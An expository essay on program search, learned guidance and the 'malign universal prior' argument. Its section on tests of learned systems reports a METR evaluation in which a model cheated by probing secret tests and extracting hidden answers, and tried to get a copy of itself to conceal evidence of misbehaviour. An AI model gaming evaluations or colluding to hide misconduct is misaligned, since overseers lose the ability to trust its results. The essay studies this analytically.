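The estimate counts only the computation inside nervous systems, but Husfeldt had already noted that anyone who evolves intelligence artificially must simulate environments as well as brains. It also describes a single planet where evolution succeeded, so an engineer might need many more attempts if luck played a part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that engineers and natural selection use computation so differently that a total for one is poor evidence about the other. That objection applies to using 10⁴¹ as a forecast, but the figure can still be informative as a rough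 upper limit. Today's models learned to solve research problems in mathematics with a tiny fraction of that amount.

### Why small changes beat random draws

Selection speeds up a search when partly correct candidates score higher than completely wrong ones. Suppose the target is a string of 100 bits. Drawing whole strings at random takes 2¹⁰⁰ draws on average. If the score is the number of correct bits, a searcher can instead start with a random string, flip one randomly chosen bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. About 50 bits are wrong at first, so about half of all flips help. When only one bit is wrong, one flip in 100 helps. The average waiting times add up to 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1, or about 450 flips.

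Partial credit may also come in larger pieces. If the score rises only when a whole block of 10 bits is right, the searcher can redraw one block at a time and keep each one that raises the score. Each redraw of a wrong block has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

| What earns credit | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each correct bit | 450 |
| Each correct block of 10 bits | 30,000 |
| Only the complete string | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

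Search time depends mainly on the size of the largest piece that has to be right all at once, and much less on the total length. A 128-bit cipher key is a single piece. Kosoy's hard part would be another large piece, while Häggström expects the path to intelligence to consist mostly of small ones.

Real problems are less tidy than this example, and a search that accepts only improvements may get stuck. Evolutionary methods therefore keep many candidates at once, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive.

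### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared evolution with random search as ways to find programs that learn. Each candidate program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The instructions are drawn from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. None of them computes derivatives, so the search has to build any form of gradient descent from simpler operations.

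The evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. In each cycle it picks a few at random, copies the best one and usually makes a random change to the copy. The change can add or remove an instruction, replace a single argument, or completely rewrite one of the program's three parts. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population.

To compare random search with evolution, the researchers made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each part of the program. The simplest task was learning a linear relationship between inputs and outputs. About one random program in 10⁷ did better than a standard hand-written learner, and evolution found such programs about 5 times as often for the same number of trials. On similar but harder tasks, good programs were rarer and evolution's advantage was larger.

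When the data came from a small neural network instead, random search found no solution, but evolution found a program that trains a two-layer network by gradient descent. The program includes backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error.

In a second experiment, Real and colleagues removed the restrictions and started from empty programs, which had to evolve to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny images. The search ran up to 10,000 processes in parallel. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of objects. The best program classified 84.1% of the full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network, which the researchers had tuned with as much computation as the whole search used. Early versions of the program contained partial inventions that already improved its score. Later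 changes built on these, which random search can't do because it draws every program afresh.

People still supplied much of the structure. They divided each program into three parts, ran it on one example at a time, and chose small tasks that allowed up to 10,000 evaluations per second on each processor core. The notation had no loops, so evolution would have had to find every layer of a deeper network separately. Later systems use a language model to propose the changes, which lets the search make larger changes at each step.

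The result also depended on the tasks used to score the programs. When the researchers used data from just one small neural network, the search evolved a program that contained that network's weights as fixed numbers, so it passed without learning anything. They had to score each program on many tasks, such as 100 with different weights, before the search produced one that could learn.

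## What the first program to pass a test would be

If computing power were unlimited, a search could give every program 10^1,000 steps or more, and it would return the first program on its list that passed the test. Which program came first would depend on the test and the order of the list. It might be a capable agent, or it might be something nobody wanted, like the AutoML-Zero program that passed by storing one network's weights as fixed numbers.

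### Lookup tables and flaws in the test

Consider a test that asks for the products of n pairs of whole numbers below 1,024. Each answer takes 20 bits to write, and the questions always come in the same order. At least three kinds of program could pass, and we can assume some lengths for them:

- A lookup table prints stored answers. It needs 100 bits of code plus 20 bits for each answer.
- An exploit uses a flaw in the test. Here the testing program leaves the correct answers in memory that candidates can read, and 150 bits of code are enough to copy them.
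- A general solver multiplies the numbers. It needs 400 bits.

| Test cases | Lookup table | Exploit | General solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 bits | 150 bits | 400 bits |
| 10 | 300 bits | 150 bits | 400 bits |
| 16 | 420 bits | 150 bits | 400 bits |
| 1,000 | 20,100 bits | 150 bits | 400 bits |

Without the flaw, a search from shortest to longest returns the table when there are up to 14 cases. At 15 cases the table and the solver are equally long, and from 16 the solver is shorter. In general, the solver is shorter than the table once the number of cases exceeds (solver length − length of the table's fixed code) / (bits per answer).

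If the test has the flaw, the search finds the exploit first once the test has three or more cases. Adding cases doesn't help, because the exploit stays the same length however many answers it copies. The searcher has to find and repair the flaw, and the next search will return the shortest exploit of any flaw that remains.

The search can also find a program that is nearly right before it finds the solver. Suppose a 250-bit program multiplies correctly except in one case in 1,000, where it mishandles a carry. It can still pass if it stores a correction for each failure. Each correction takes about 32 bits, 20 for the answer and 12 to identify the question. The solver is 150 bits longer than this program, which leaves room for four corrections but not five. The test therefore needs about 5,000 cases before the search is likely to find the solver first.

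Fresh, random questions rule out a stored table, because it would have to cover all 1,048,576 possible pairs and would take 21 million bits. But with fewer than 20 questions, some wrong programs would probably still pass by luck. A search tries about 2⁴⁰⁰ programs before it reaches the solver, and a wrong program guesses a 20-bit answer correctly about once in 2²⁰ attempts.

Many real tests are so short that a search like this would find a table of answers before a general solver. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each take up 2,000 bits in total, or 250 bytes, half the length of Massalin's printf. If a general solver took a megabyte, the test would need about four million such questions before the solver became shorter than the table. Keeping some questions secret doesn't help if the searcher rejects a program that fails them and then resumes the search, because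 those questions become part of the test.

### How the order changes the winner

Ordering programs by length ignores their running time, so the first one to pass the test may be too slow for any real computer. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that for some outputs, many of the shortest programs are so slow that no computable formula gives an upper limit on their running time.

Levin's order ranks programs by the sum used in Kt, so it counts running time as well as length. Schmidhuber proposed a related weighting called the speed prior. He assumed that whatever generates our observations has limited computing resources, so outputs that are slow to compute should be unlikely. He required the total probability of all outputs that no program can compute within t steps to be at most proportional to 1/t.

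He defined the speed prior with a coin-tossing procedure. A program starts with an allowance of one step. When it uses up its allowance, a toss either doubles the allowance or ends the run. Whenever the program needs another bit of its own code, a toss supplies the bit and the allowance halves. Each bit therefore halves the program's probability twice, because one toss must give the right bit and another must restore the allowance. A program of l bits that needs t steps gets a weight of about 2^(−2l)/t.

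Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a version that follows Levin's sum directly and gives the program a weight of 2^(−l)/t. The two versions can disagree:

| | Short, slow program | Longer, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 bits | 260 bits |
| Running time | 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 2³⁰ steps |
| Levin's sum | 300 | 290 |
| Weight in Filan and colleagues' version | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁹⁰ |
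| Weight in Schmidhuber's version | about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | about 2⁻⁵⁵⁰ |

Levin's order and the newer version of the speed prior favour the fast program. Schmidhuber's version favours the slow one, despite the prior's name, because it penalises program length twice as heavily.

A predictor that penalizes running time can still predict well. Filan and colleagues proved that if a sequence follows a fixed rule computable in polynomial time, a predictor using their prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But no algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time in general, so neither is practical.

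The order also depends on the programming language, as AIXI's weights do. In a language with a built-in multiplication command, the solver might be only 50 bits long, and the search would reach it before both the table and the exploit from the first case. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises this as an objection to treating any ranking of programs by length as objective. Predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but a search with a short test may stop long before that.

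### Why the shortest program might simulate a world

A record of observations can also serve as a test, as it does for AIXI. AIXI starts by giving each program a weight that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. Researchers call these weights the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. A predictor can use them in the same way to forecast the next observation.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) considers programs that predict what a particular person will type. One program could simulate the person and the surrounding room, while another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning. The second takes vastly more steps, but it may be shorter, because the universe may have started in a much simpler state than the room is in now.

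The second program also has to find the person's typing within its simulated universe. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and has existed for about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Picking out one cubic metre and one second takes about 327 bits, or 41 bytes, unless the place has a shorter description. A rule for reading the keyboard would add more. If physical events involve chance, the program also needs bits to specify how the relevant ones turned out. Even so, the whole program might be shorter than one that stores everything needed to predict the person directly.

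Xu suggests that an even shorter program might simulate a different universe with simpler laws, whose inhabitants simulate ours. He compares this to an invented language, python^10, which is Python except that the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it with a single command. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, those short programs would bypass them.

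An even shorter program can run every computable universe. Schmidhuber describes one that does this by running all programs in turn, so it computes our universe too if ours is computable. But it doesn't pass the test unless it also picks out the right part of its output, and that takes extra bits, just as specifying a book in Borges's library does.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

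Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that simulated worlds like these could make the universal prior "malign". Their inhabitants might deliberately predict accurately for a long time, then change their predictions to influence the people who rely on them. Xu's essay restates the argument and collects objections to it.

The argument works only if some very short programs produce intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People have written it in as few as 6 bytes in some programming languages. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output from one cell, for a total of about 16 bytes. Nobody has shown that any pattern this small leads to intelligent life. But Xu's full range of program lengths is 10 to 1,000 bytes, and some set of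 simple laws within that range may well be enough.

The inhabitants must also want to interfere. If they discovered that their physics was simple, they could infer that their world carries a lot of weight in the universal prior, and that influencing its output could affect decisions in other universes. Working out how to do this would take computing power that they might prefer to use for other things. Groups with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that some worlds would have computing power to spare, and that weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple world could dominate a given decision. Only a few such worlds need to exist for the argument to work.

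It is less clear whether the inhabitants could control the output. The simplest rules for reading output from a world, such as printing the state of one cell from the first moment onward, would fix much of the output before any life appeared. Christiano replies that an ordinary simulation of our own universe has a similar problem, because it also has to specify a late starting time and a location that is hard to describe. The inhabitants' program only has to be shorter than other programs that predict equally well.

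The inhabitants also can't find out which feature of their world the program copies to its output, because the copying has no effect inside that world. They could send the same message through many features at once, but they would still have to guess which ones to use.

The inhabitants may have an advantage in locating the prediction they want to influence. A program that simulates our universe directly needs something like the 327-bit address above. The inhabitants could instead find important predictions by reasoning about other universes, which takes time but doesn't lengthen the program. If they divided their efforts equally among a billion predictions, each would get a billionth of their program's weight, which is equivalent to adding 30 bits to the program. On these figures, they would have nearly 300 bits left for simulating their world and reaching its output.

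That comparison leaves out programs that could contain a direct rule for finding predictions that matter to people who use the universal prior. Such a program would have the same advantage, but no inhabitants who might later change its output. Christiano's argument requires the rule for producing inhabitants, plus the extra bits needed for their guesses, to be shorter than this direct rule. Nobody knows whether it is, so his conclusion is a serious possibility but far from established.

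A program can predict correctly and then switch to manipulation without extra code for the switch, if the switch follows from the plans of the inhabitants of the world it simulates. Similarly, the code for the Game of Life doesn't list the patterns that appear in it. This weakens the objection in Xu's essay that such a program must be longer than one that never switches.

### Whether the argument applies to practical methods

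Penalising running time makes simulated worlds less likely to win, but the penalty may be too small. Levin's sum penalises a simulation of 10¹²⁰ steps, Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe, as much as 399 extra bits of program, or about 50 bytes. Xu guesses that anyone using the universal prior for an important decision would already have given it at least a million bytes of observations. A fast program that has to store much of what it knows about the world could easily be more than 50 bytes longer than the simulation. The penalty would be much larger for worlds with quantum physics than for worlds like the Game of Life, because the known general methods for simulating quantum physics on ordinary computers take exponentially more steps.

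Xu also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even a fast program may run other programs that waste time. For example, a program might search for a neural network and then use it. Requiring a fast network could slow the search so much that the whole program would take longer.

A 2024 forum post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the inhabitants couldn't work out what to do. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so they could only simulate people who use a practical approximation of it. A practical method would favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to a slow simulation of a whole world. The inhabitants could therefore influence the universal prior, but the only people whose behaviour they could predict would be using methods they couldn't influence.

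The post adds that the inhabitants can't use simulation to learn how someone running their world will read an output before they produce it. If they simulate that person, the copy of their world inside the simulation always lags behind the original.

A commenter replies that people often influence a process without simulating it in full. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without simulating the government. The inhabitants may likewise not need an exact simulation, but the example doesn't address how they could influence a method that gives their world almost no weight.

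The post's author replies that a small departure from an ideal model can completely change a result. For example, a thin layer of slow air around a wing greatly affects the forces on the wing. Until someone describes a specific practical method and shows how the inhabitants could influence it, the objection is a good reason to doubt that the argument applies in practice.

A reviewer commenting under Xu's essay argues the opposite, that the danger doesn't depend on the details of the universal prior. In the reviewer's view, any powerful system, including a neural network or a system based on a speed prior, might be vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, judges theories by how well they explain its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations might be simulating it. Another commenter finds it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such chain of reasoning,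 and expects ordinary experience to outweigh it. The extension to neural networks is a conjecture without experimental support.

Anyone who searched for an agent by enumeration would first face two simpler problems: lookup tables and short programs that exploit flaws in the test. A program that simulates a world can be the first to pass only if the test is long enough to rule out the tables and sound enough to rule out the exploits.

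### Tests of learned systems

Tests also select learned systems. Training keeps the changes to a network that improve its score, and developers use further tests to choose which models to release. A learned system can find flaws in those tests without an exhaustive search.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

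The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

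| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures doesn't show whether the model could have solved the tasks properly. METR also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

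The highest estimate probably reflects the tests more than the model's ability. In the multiplication example, copying the answers took the same amount of code regardless of the number of questions. Similarly, extracting a hidden answer may be no harder for a task that would take a person weeks than for one that would take an hour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI reported incidents from its own monitoring. In some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

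## How learned guesses shorten a search for programs or proofs

Suppose a search draws programs independently at random until one passes the test. If q(p) is the probability of drawing a particular program p, the search takes 1/q(p) draws on average to find p, so doubling q(p) halves the average. When all 200-bit strings are equally likely, q(p) is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the average is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ draws. Learning can change the proposal distribution q so that programs likely to work come up more often, although the number of possible programs stays the same.

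### Reusing parts of earlier solutions

Suppose the 200-bit solver consists of five 40-bit parts, each of which solves some easier task on its own. A searcher who has already solved 256 easier tasks, including those five, can store the solutions in a library and give each an 8-bit name. The solver is then a list of five names, or 40 bits. Finding it takes about 2⁴⁰ draws, or 1.1 × 10¹², which is 2¹⁶⁰ times fewer than without the library.

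The library must also be filled, which takes 2⁴⁰ draws for each of the 256 parts, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in total. If each draw takes 10⁹ operations to test, this is still less than a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The saving depends on the tasks sharing parts. Probabilities add up to 1, so making programs built from the library more likely makes other programs less likely. A searcher can limit this loss by taking half the draws from the library and half from plain strings. If the library is useless, the search then takes about twice as long as it would without one.

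Any proposal distribution q corresponds to a code that writes a program p in about −log₂ q(p) bits, so doubling a program's probability shortens its code by one bit. A method for compressing good solutions can therefore also be used to guess them sooner.

### Solomonoff's training sequences

Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, turned this connection into a plan for educating a machine. The machine works through a training sequence, a list of problems ordered from easy to hard. It applies universal search to each problem, with a "guiding probability distribution" that determines how much time each program gets. At the start, if k symbols could come next in a program, each has probability 1/k. After solving each problem, the machine updates the distribution so that useful pieces of the solution become more likely.

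In his example, generating and testing a candidate takes a millionth of a second, and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The search takes about the test time divided by the probability, or 10¹⁰ seconds (more than 300 years). If the machine can compress the solution's code to half its length, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

A compression program had already shrunk one file of Lisp code to less than a sixth of its size. Much of that came from abbreviating long function names, which doesn't help find new solutions. Solomonoff guessed that the remaining compression would still be a factor of two or perhaps three.

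If the trainer knows a solution to a problem, the time needed to test that solution divided by its current probability gives an upper limit on the search time. Solomonoff called this quotient the problem's conceptual jump size. A good training sequence keeps the jump size of every problem small. To design such a sequence, the trainer can take a hard problem, break its solution into simpler functions, and set problems that those functions solve.

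Solomonoff thought that his methods for designing training sequences, updating the distribution and measuring progress were "adequate for designing a true AGI", though he had worked mainly on elementary algebra. If a machine failed to learn, he would blame the training sequence or the updates, which makes his claim hard to refute. The trainer also needs to know how to solve a hard problem before breaking it into steps, so the method doesn't explain how to find solutions that nobody knows.

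In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) implemented a good part of such a system for programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. He tried a strong general-purpose compressor as the guide, but most of the programs it generated were not valid Scheme. He therefore assigned probabilities to Scheme's grammar rules and raised the probabilities of those used in earlier solutions.

This adds only a limited amount of information, because the grammar has a fixed number of rules. Özkural also added whole solutions to the grammar as new building blocks, with the newest getting half of the probability assigned to earlier solutions. He reports that the updates worked as expected on toy problems.

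### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber tested incremental learning on an ordinary personal computer. When his system, OOPS, solves a task, it stores the program permanently. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that continue the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. Both kinds can call, copy and edit stored code. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so OOPS can discover a better way of searching.

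The main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short program that calls itself can generate every move.

OOPS first searched for programs built from 71 instructions, and in a week it couldn't solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with more than three disks. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and gave it an easier task first: writing n ones followed by n twos, for every n up to 30. It solved this in about 0.3 days with a program that calls itself. Within about three more days, it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

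The first three of the puzzle program's ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution. Having to guess those three makes the program about 330 times less likely, but they make the remaining seven about 700,000 times more likely. The overall gain is a factor of about 2,000, which Schmidhuber puts at "1000 or so". He estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

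The choice of instructions mattered even more:

| Starting point | Probability of finding a solver in one draw |
|---|---|
| 73 instructions, no easier task first | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 73 instructions, after the easier task | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Only the instructions the solver needs, no easier task first | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Even in the first two rows, Schmidhuber had supplied instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and had made several useful instructions more likely. Removing every unnecessary instruction would have helped over 10,000 times more than the training did, but that required knowing the solution. The experiment shows that experience on one task can speed up the search on another, although a person chose both the tasks and the language.

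OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks when it gets a single hard one, and solving a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. Schmidhuber also calculated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit for one minute, might find 200 additional bits of program between one solution and the next, for a solver that needs 10²⁰ steps. He expects 300 additional bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

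### Searching with a learned policy

OOPS needed days partly because its probabilities depended little on the situation. A neural network can instead estimate which action should come next in each situation. Researchers call such a rule for choosing actions a policy. The probability of a sequence of actions under a policy is the product of the probabilities of its individual actions.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) adapts universal search to this setting. Its method, Levin tree search, examines action sequences in increasing order of length divided by probability. If a solution has d actions and probability π, the search examines at most d/π sequences before finding a solution.

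To prove the bound, let c be the value of d/π for the solution. The search examines only sequences whose length is at most c times their probability. These sequences form a tree. The probabilities of the tree's end points add up to at most 1, so the lengths of its branches add up to at most c. Every sequence examined lies on one of those branches, so the search examines at most c sequences.

The search has to divide each sequence's probability by its length, because if it always took the most probable sequence next, it could follow an endless branch whose probability stays at 1/2 and never look at a solution whose probability is 1/4.

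The following limits apply to a solution of 40 moves with four possible moves at each step:

| Policy | Every right move has probability 0.9 | One right move has probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 2,700 | 2.4 billion |
| Learned policy with 1% random choice | 3,600 | 1.3 million |
| No learning, all moves equally likely | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

The benefit of good guesses multiplies with each step, but one confident mistake can undo much of it. Mixing in a little random choice makes an easy search slightly longer but protects against the worst mistakes.

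Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A search with equal probabilities solved 88 levels within a limit of 100,000 positions per level. With a trained network as the policy, the search solved all 1,000 and examined 6.6 million positions in total. Adding 1% random choice reduced the total to 5.0 million. LAMA, a planning program that uses no learned policy, also solved every level and examined 3.2 million positions.

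Two levels accounted for most of the positions that the learned policy's search examined. It examined about 2.7 million positions on the other 998 levels, fewer than LAMA's 3.1 million, and almost 4 million on those two. The network had learned only from the roughly 65% of levels it could solve in a single attempt, so it had little experience of the hardest ones.

Training the network took 3.5 billion steps, over 500 times as many as the search needed for all 1,000 levels. Blind searches of 35,000 levels would take the same number of steps if each ran to the 100,000-step limit. A learned policy therefore moves much of the computation into training, which reduces the total when people reuse the policy on enough problems.

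With the same policy, the search can't do much better than its guarantee. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of sequences whose cost is no higher than the solution's. When each step has two equally likely actions, this bound is close to the size of the whole tree down to the solution's depth.

The method also works with language models. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) treats the steps of written reasoning as actions and uses a language model to assign each step a probability. The same bound applies, but the search still depends on how much probability the model assigns to a path that works.

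### Finding useful intermediate steps

Levin tree search multiplies all the probabilities from the start of the path, even after the search has clearly made progress. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, let it restart from promising points. Their method runs a search from every point it has reached and divides the time among these searches using a set of weights.

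They illustrate the benefit with a tree that splits in two at each of 100 steps. One of its 2¹⁰⁰ end points is a solution. Halfway down, 1,000 points have a visible clue, and the solution lies below one of them. A simple method finds all the clues and then searches below each one, which takes at most about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ visits. Ordinary Levin tree search needs at least 6.3 × 10²⁹ visits in the worst case.

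In the best case, dividing a search of T steps at q points reduces it to about q times the q-th root of T steps, ignoring a constant factor. For T = 2¹⁰⁰ and ten points, that is about 10,000 steps. This requires the subtasks to be about equally hard and the weights to single out the right points. If one subtask is much harder than the others, it accounts for most of the search time. Accordingly, the hardest subtask determines the bound in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026).

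Following misleading clues also takes time. Orseau and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it knows where all the clues are. In a search for proofs, a clue might be a lemma, an intermediate result that looks useful. The researchers expect a system could learn to recognise such clues, but they left this for later work.

### How much past data can help

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) ask how much faster any universal solver could become by learning from past data. They consider a system that reaches a solution through a series of steps h, such as a language model's written reasoning. If h takes T steps and the system gives it probability ν(h), the search time is about T/ν(h), as in Levin tree search.

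Let ℓ(h) be the code length −log₂ ν(h), and let ℓ(h | D) be its value after the system has learned from data D. The same solution has the same T before and after learning, so T cancels when we compare the search times:

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D).

In the library example, the code length falls from 200 bits to 40, which makes the search 2¹⁶⁰ times faster. Likewise, a hint that supplies 10 relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

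With the best possible compression, the difference becomes the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution. This is the number of bits the data would save in the shortest description of the solution. Achille and Soatto summarise the result as "information is speed". The equation follows almost directly from their definition of search time, as they acknowledge, so its main value is that it gives exact units to a familiar idea.

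The result assumes that a checker can recognise a correct solution. It also describes the best possible learning. No computer can calculate the shortest descriptions in general, and an actual training method may extract much less from the same data.

The source of the tasks also limits the speed-up. If past and future tasks come independently from one random process, past tasks can help with a new one only by revealing something about that process. The speed-up is at most about 2ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the shortest description of the process. A process with a 50-bit description allows a speed-up of at most about 2⁵⁰, however many examples it produces.

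Learning helps when tasks draw on a large stock of common facts and methods. It helps little when solutions are drawn from the universal prior, even though those solutions tend to have short descriptions. The prior itself has a very short description, so there is little to learn about it, and two solutions drawn from it usually share almost nothing.

Achille and Soatto argue that human language has no such fixed limit. Their argument relies on Hilberg's law, under which the information shared by two successive stretches of text grows as a power of their length. They take the power to be about 0.8, so doubling both stretches would multiply the shared information by about 1.7. They use a generalised version of the law to predict how much faster a model becomes with more training data.

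One of the paper's practical estimates looks wrong. The September 2025 version suggests that solutions of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) require about 100,000 tokens of training data, which it gets by raising the solution's length to the power 1.25. But the paper's formula for the power, 1/(1 − 0.8), gives 5, which would mean 10²⁰ tokens if the other constants are the same. The error doesn't affect the equation for the speed-up.

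### When more computing power replaces learning

With a checker and unlimited time, a system can solve every solvable problem without learning anything. Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more computing power could therefore score higher by relying more on brute force. They call such models "savants" and propose measuring success per unit of time or computation.

If each test takes 10⁹ operations, a brute-force search using the largest known training budget can find answers of only about 58 bits, so a system would need guidance to find a 200-bit answer. High scores on problems with long answers are therefore evidence of useful guidance, unless a flaw in the test lets a shorter answer pass. A score that ignores computing time doesn't measure how good the guidance is.

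### Learning a rule from a few examples

In many tasks, the searcher has only examples of the right answers and wants a program that will also work on new inputs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of finding such a program: enumeration, gradient descent and guesses from a language model.

Enumeration needs surprisingly few examples. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it gets m random examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). For programs of L characters from an alphabet of A characters, there are at most A^L candidates. Multiplying their number by this chance gives an upper limit on the probability that any bad program fits all the examples. Singhal and colleagues use a version that also covers shorter programs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the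 first program that fits has an error rate of at most

[L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

For a program of 10 characters from an alphabet of 128, about 1,200 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence, but a search for that program may have to try 1.2 × 10²¹ candidates. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the program's length, while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

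LLM-PV prompts a language model to propose programs and then runs them. In the experiments, GPT-5 received 100 labelled examples and proposed up to five Python programs. The system tested these on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. It didn't change the model's weights or give the model its proposals' scores.

If each proposal is good with probability p, the system needs about 1/p proposals on average to find a good one. When p is high, the system checks few candidates, so it also needs little data to check them. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 fresh examples, so the chance that any of five such programs passes is at most 3%.

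There were 13 tasks. Some asked whether a string was a palindrome, whether its brackets matched, or whether a number was prime. Others asked for a parity, meaning whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. The researchers compared LLM-PV with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others that already had general training, using the same 200 examples. The models had between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. This table gives the accuracy on new inputs of length 100, where guessing would score about 50%:

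| Task | Best trained transformer | LLM-PV |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 unknown positions | 51.3% | 100% |
| Palindromes | 51.6% | 100% |
| Prime numbers | 58.9% | 100% |
| Whether the number plus 47 is prime | 60.3% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.2% | 50.1% |

LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Even with 100,000 training examples, a smaller transformer trained from scratch fitted all of them but did little better than chance on new 10-position parities. Gradient descent is known to struggle with parity, so these tasks are an especially hard test for it.

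GPT-5's training data almost certainly included palindromes, parity and primality tests. One recorded run on prime numbers began with simple rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm. The comparison is therefore between a model with a vast amount of prior training and models with much less.

Prior knowledge explains only part of the parity result. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, and only the examples show which ones matter. Someone who suspected a parity rule could find most or all of the positions by solving simultaneous equations. GPT-5's earlier training helped by making parity one of the rules worth considering.

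Singhal and colleagues added 47 to each number to make it harder for the model to rely on memorised facts about primes. They take the 80.6% accuracy as evidence that the model often finds a real computational rule. The fall from 100% also shows that a small change to a familiar rule can make the rule harder to find.

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Programs for it are widely available, so the model could probably reproduce one, but the examples give no visible hint that the labels come from it. As with the cipher, a search can be hard even when the program is short.

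LLM-PV had no clear advantage on ordinary tables of data, such as records about income or health. It came first on one of five such datasets and was close to standard methods on the others. Those datasets may have no short exact rule to find.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

LLM-PV makes a few independent guesses, whereas FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, builds on its best earlier programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A person writes a scoring procedure and most of a program, and a language model repeatedly rewrites one function, using prompts that include earlier versions that scored well.

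One problem was to find a large cap set, a collection of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with each coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, there are 6,561 points and 2^6,561 possible collections. FunSearch looked for a short program that builds a cap set, rather than searching the collections directly. It found a program that builds one with 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

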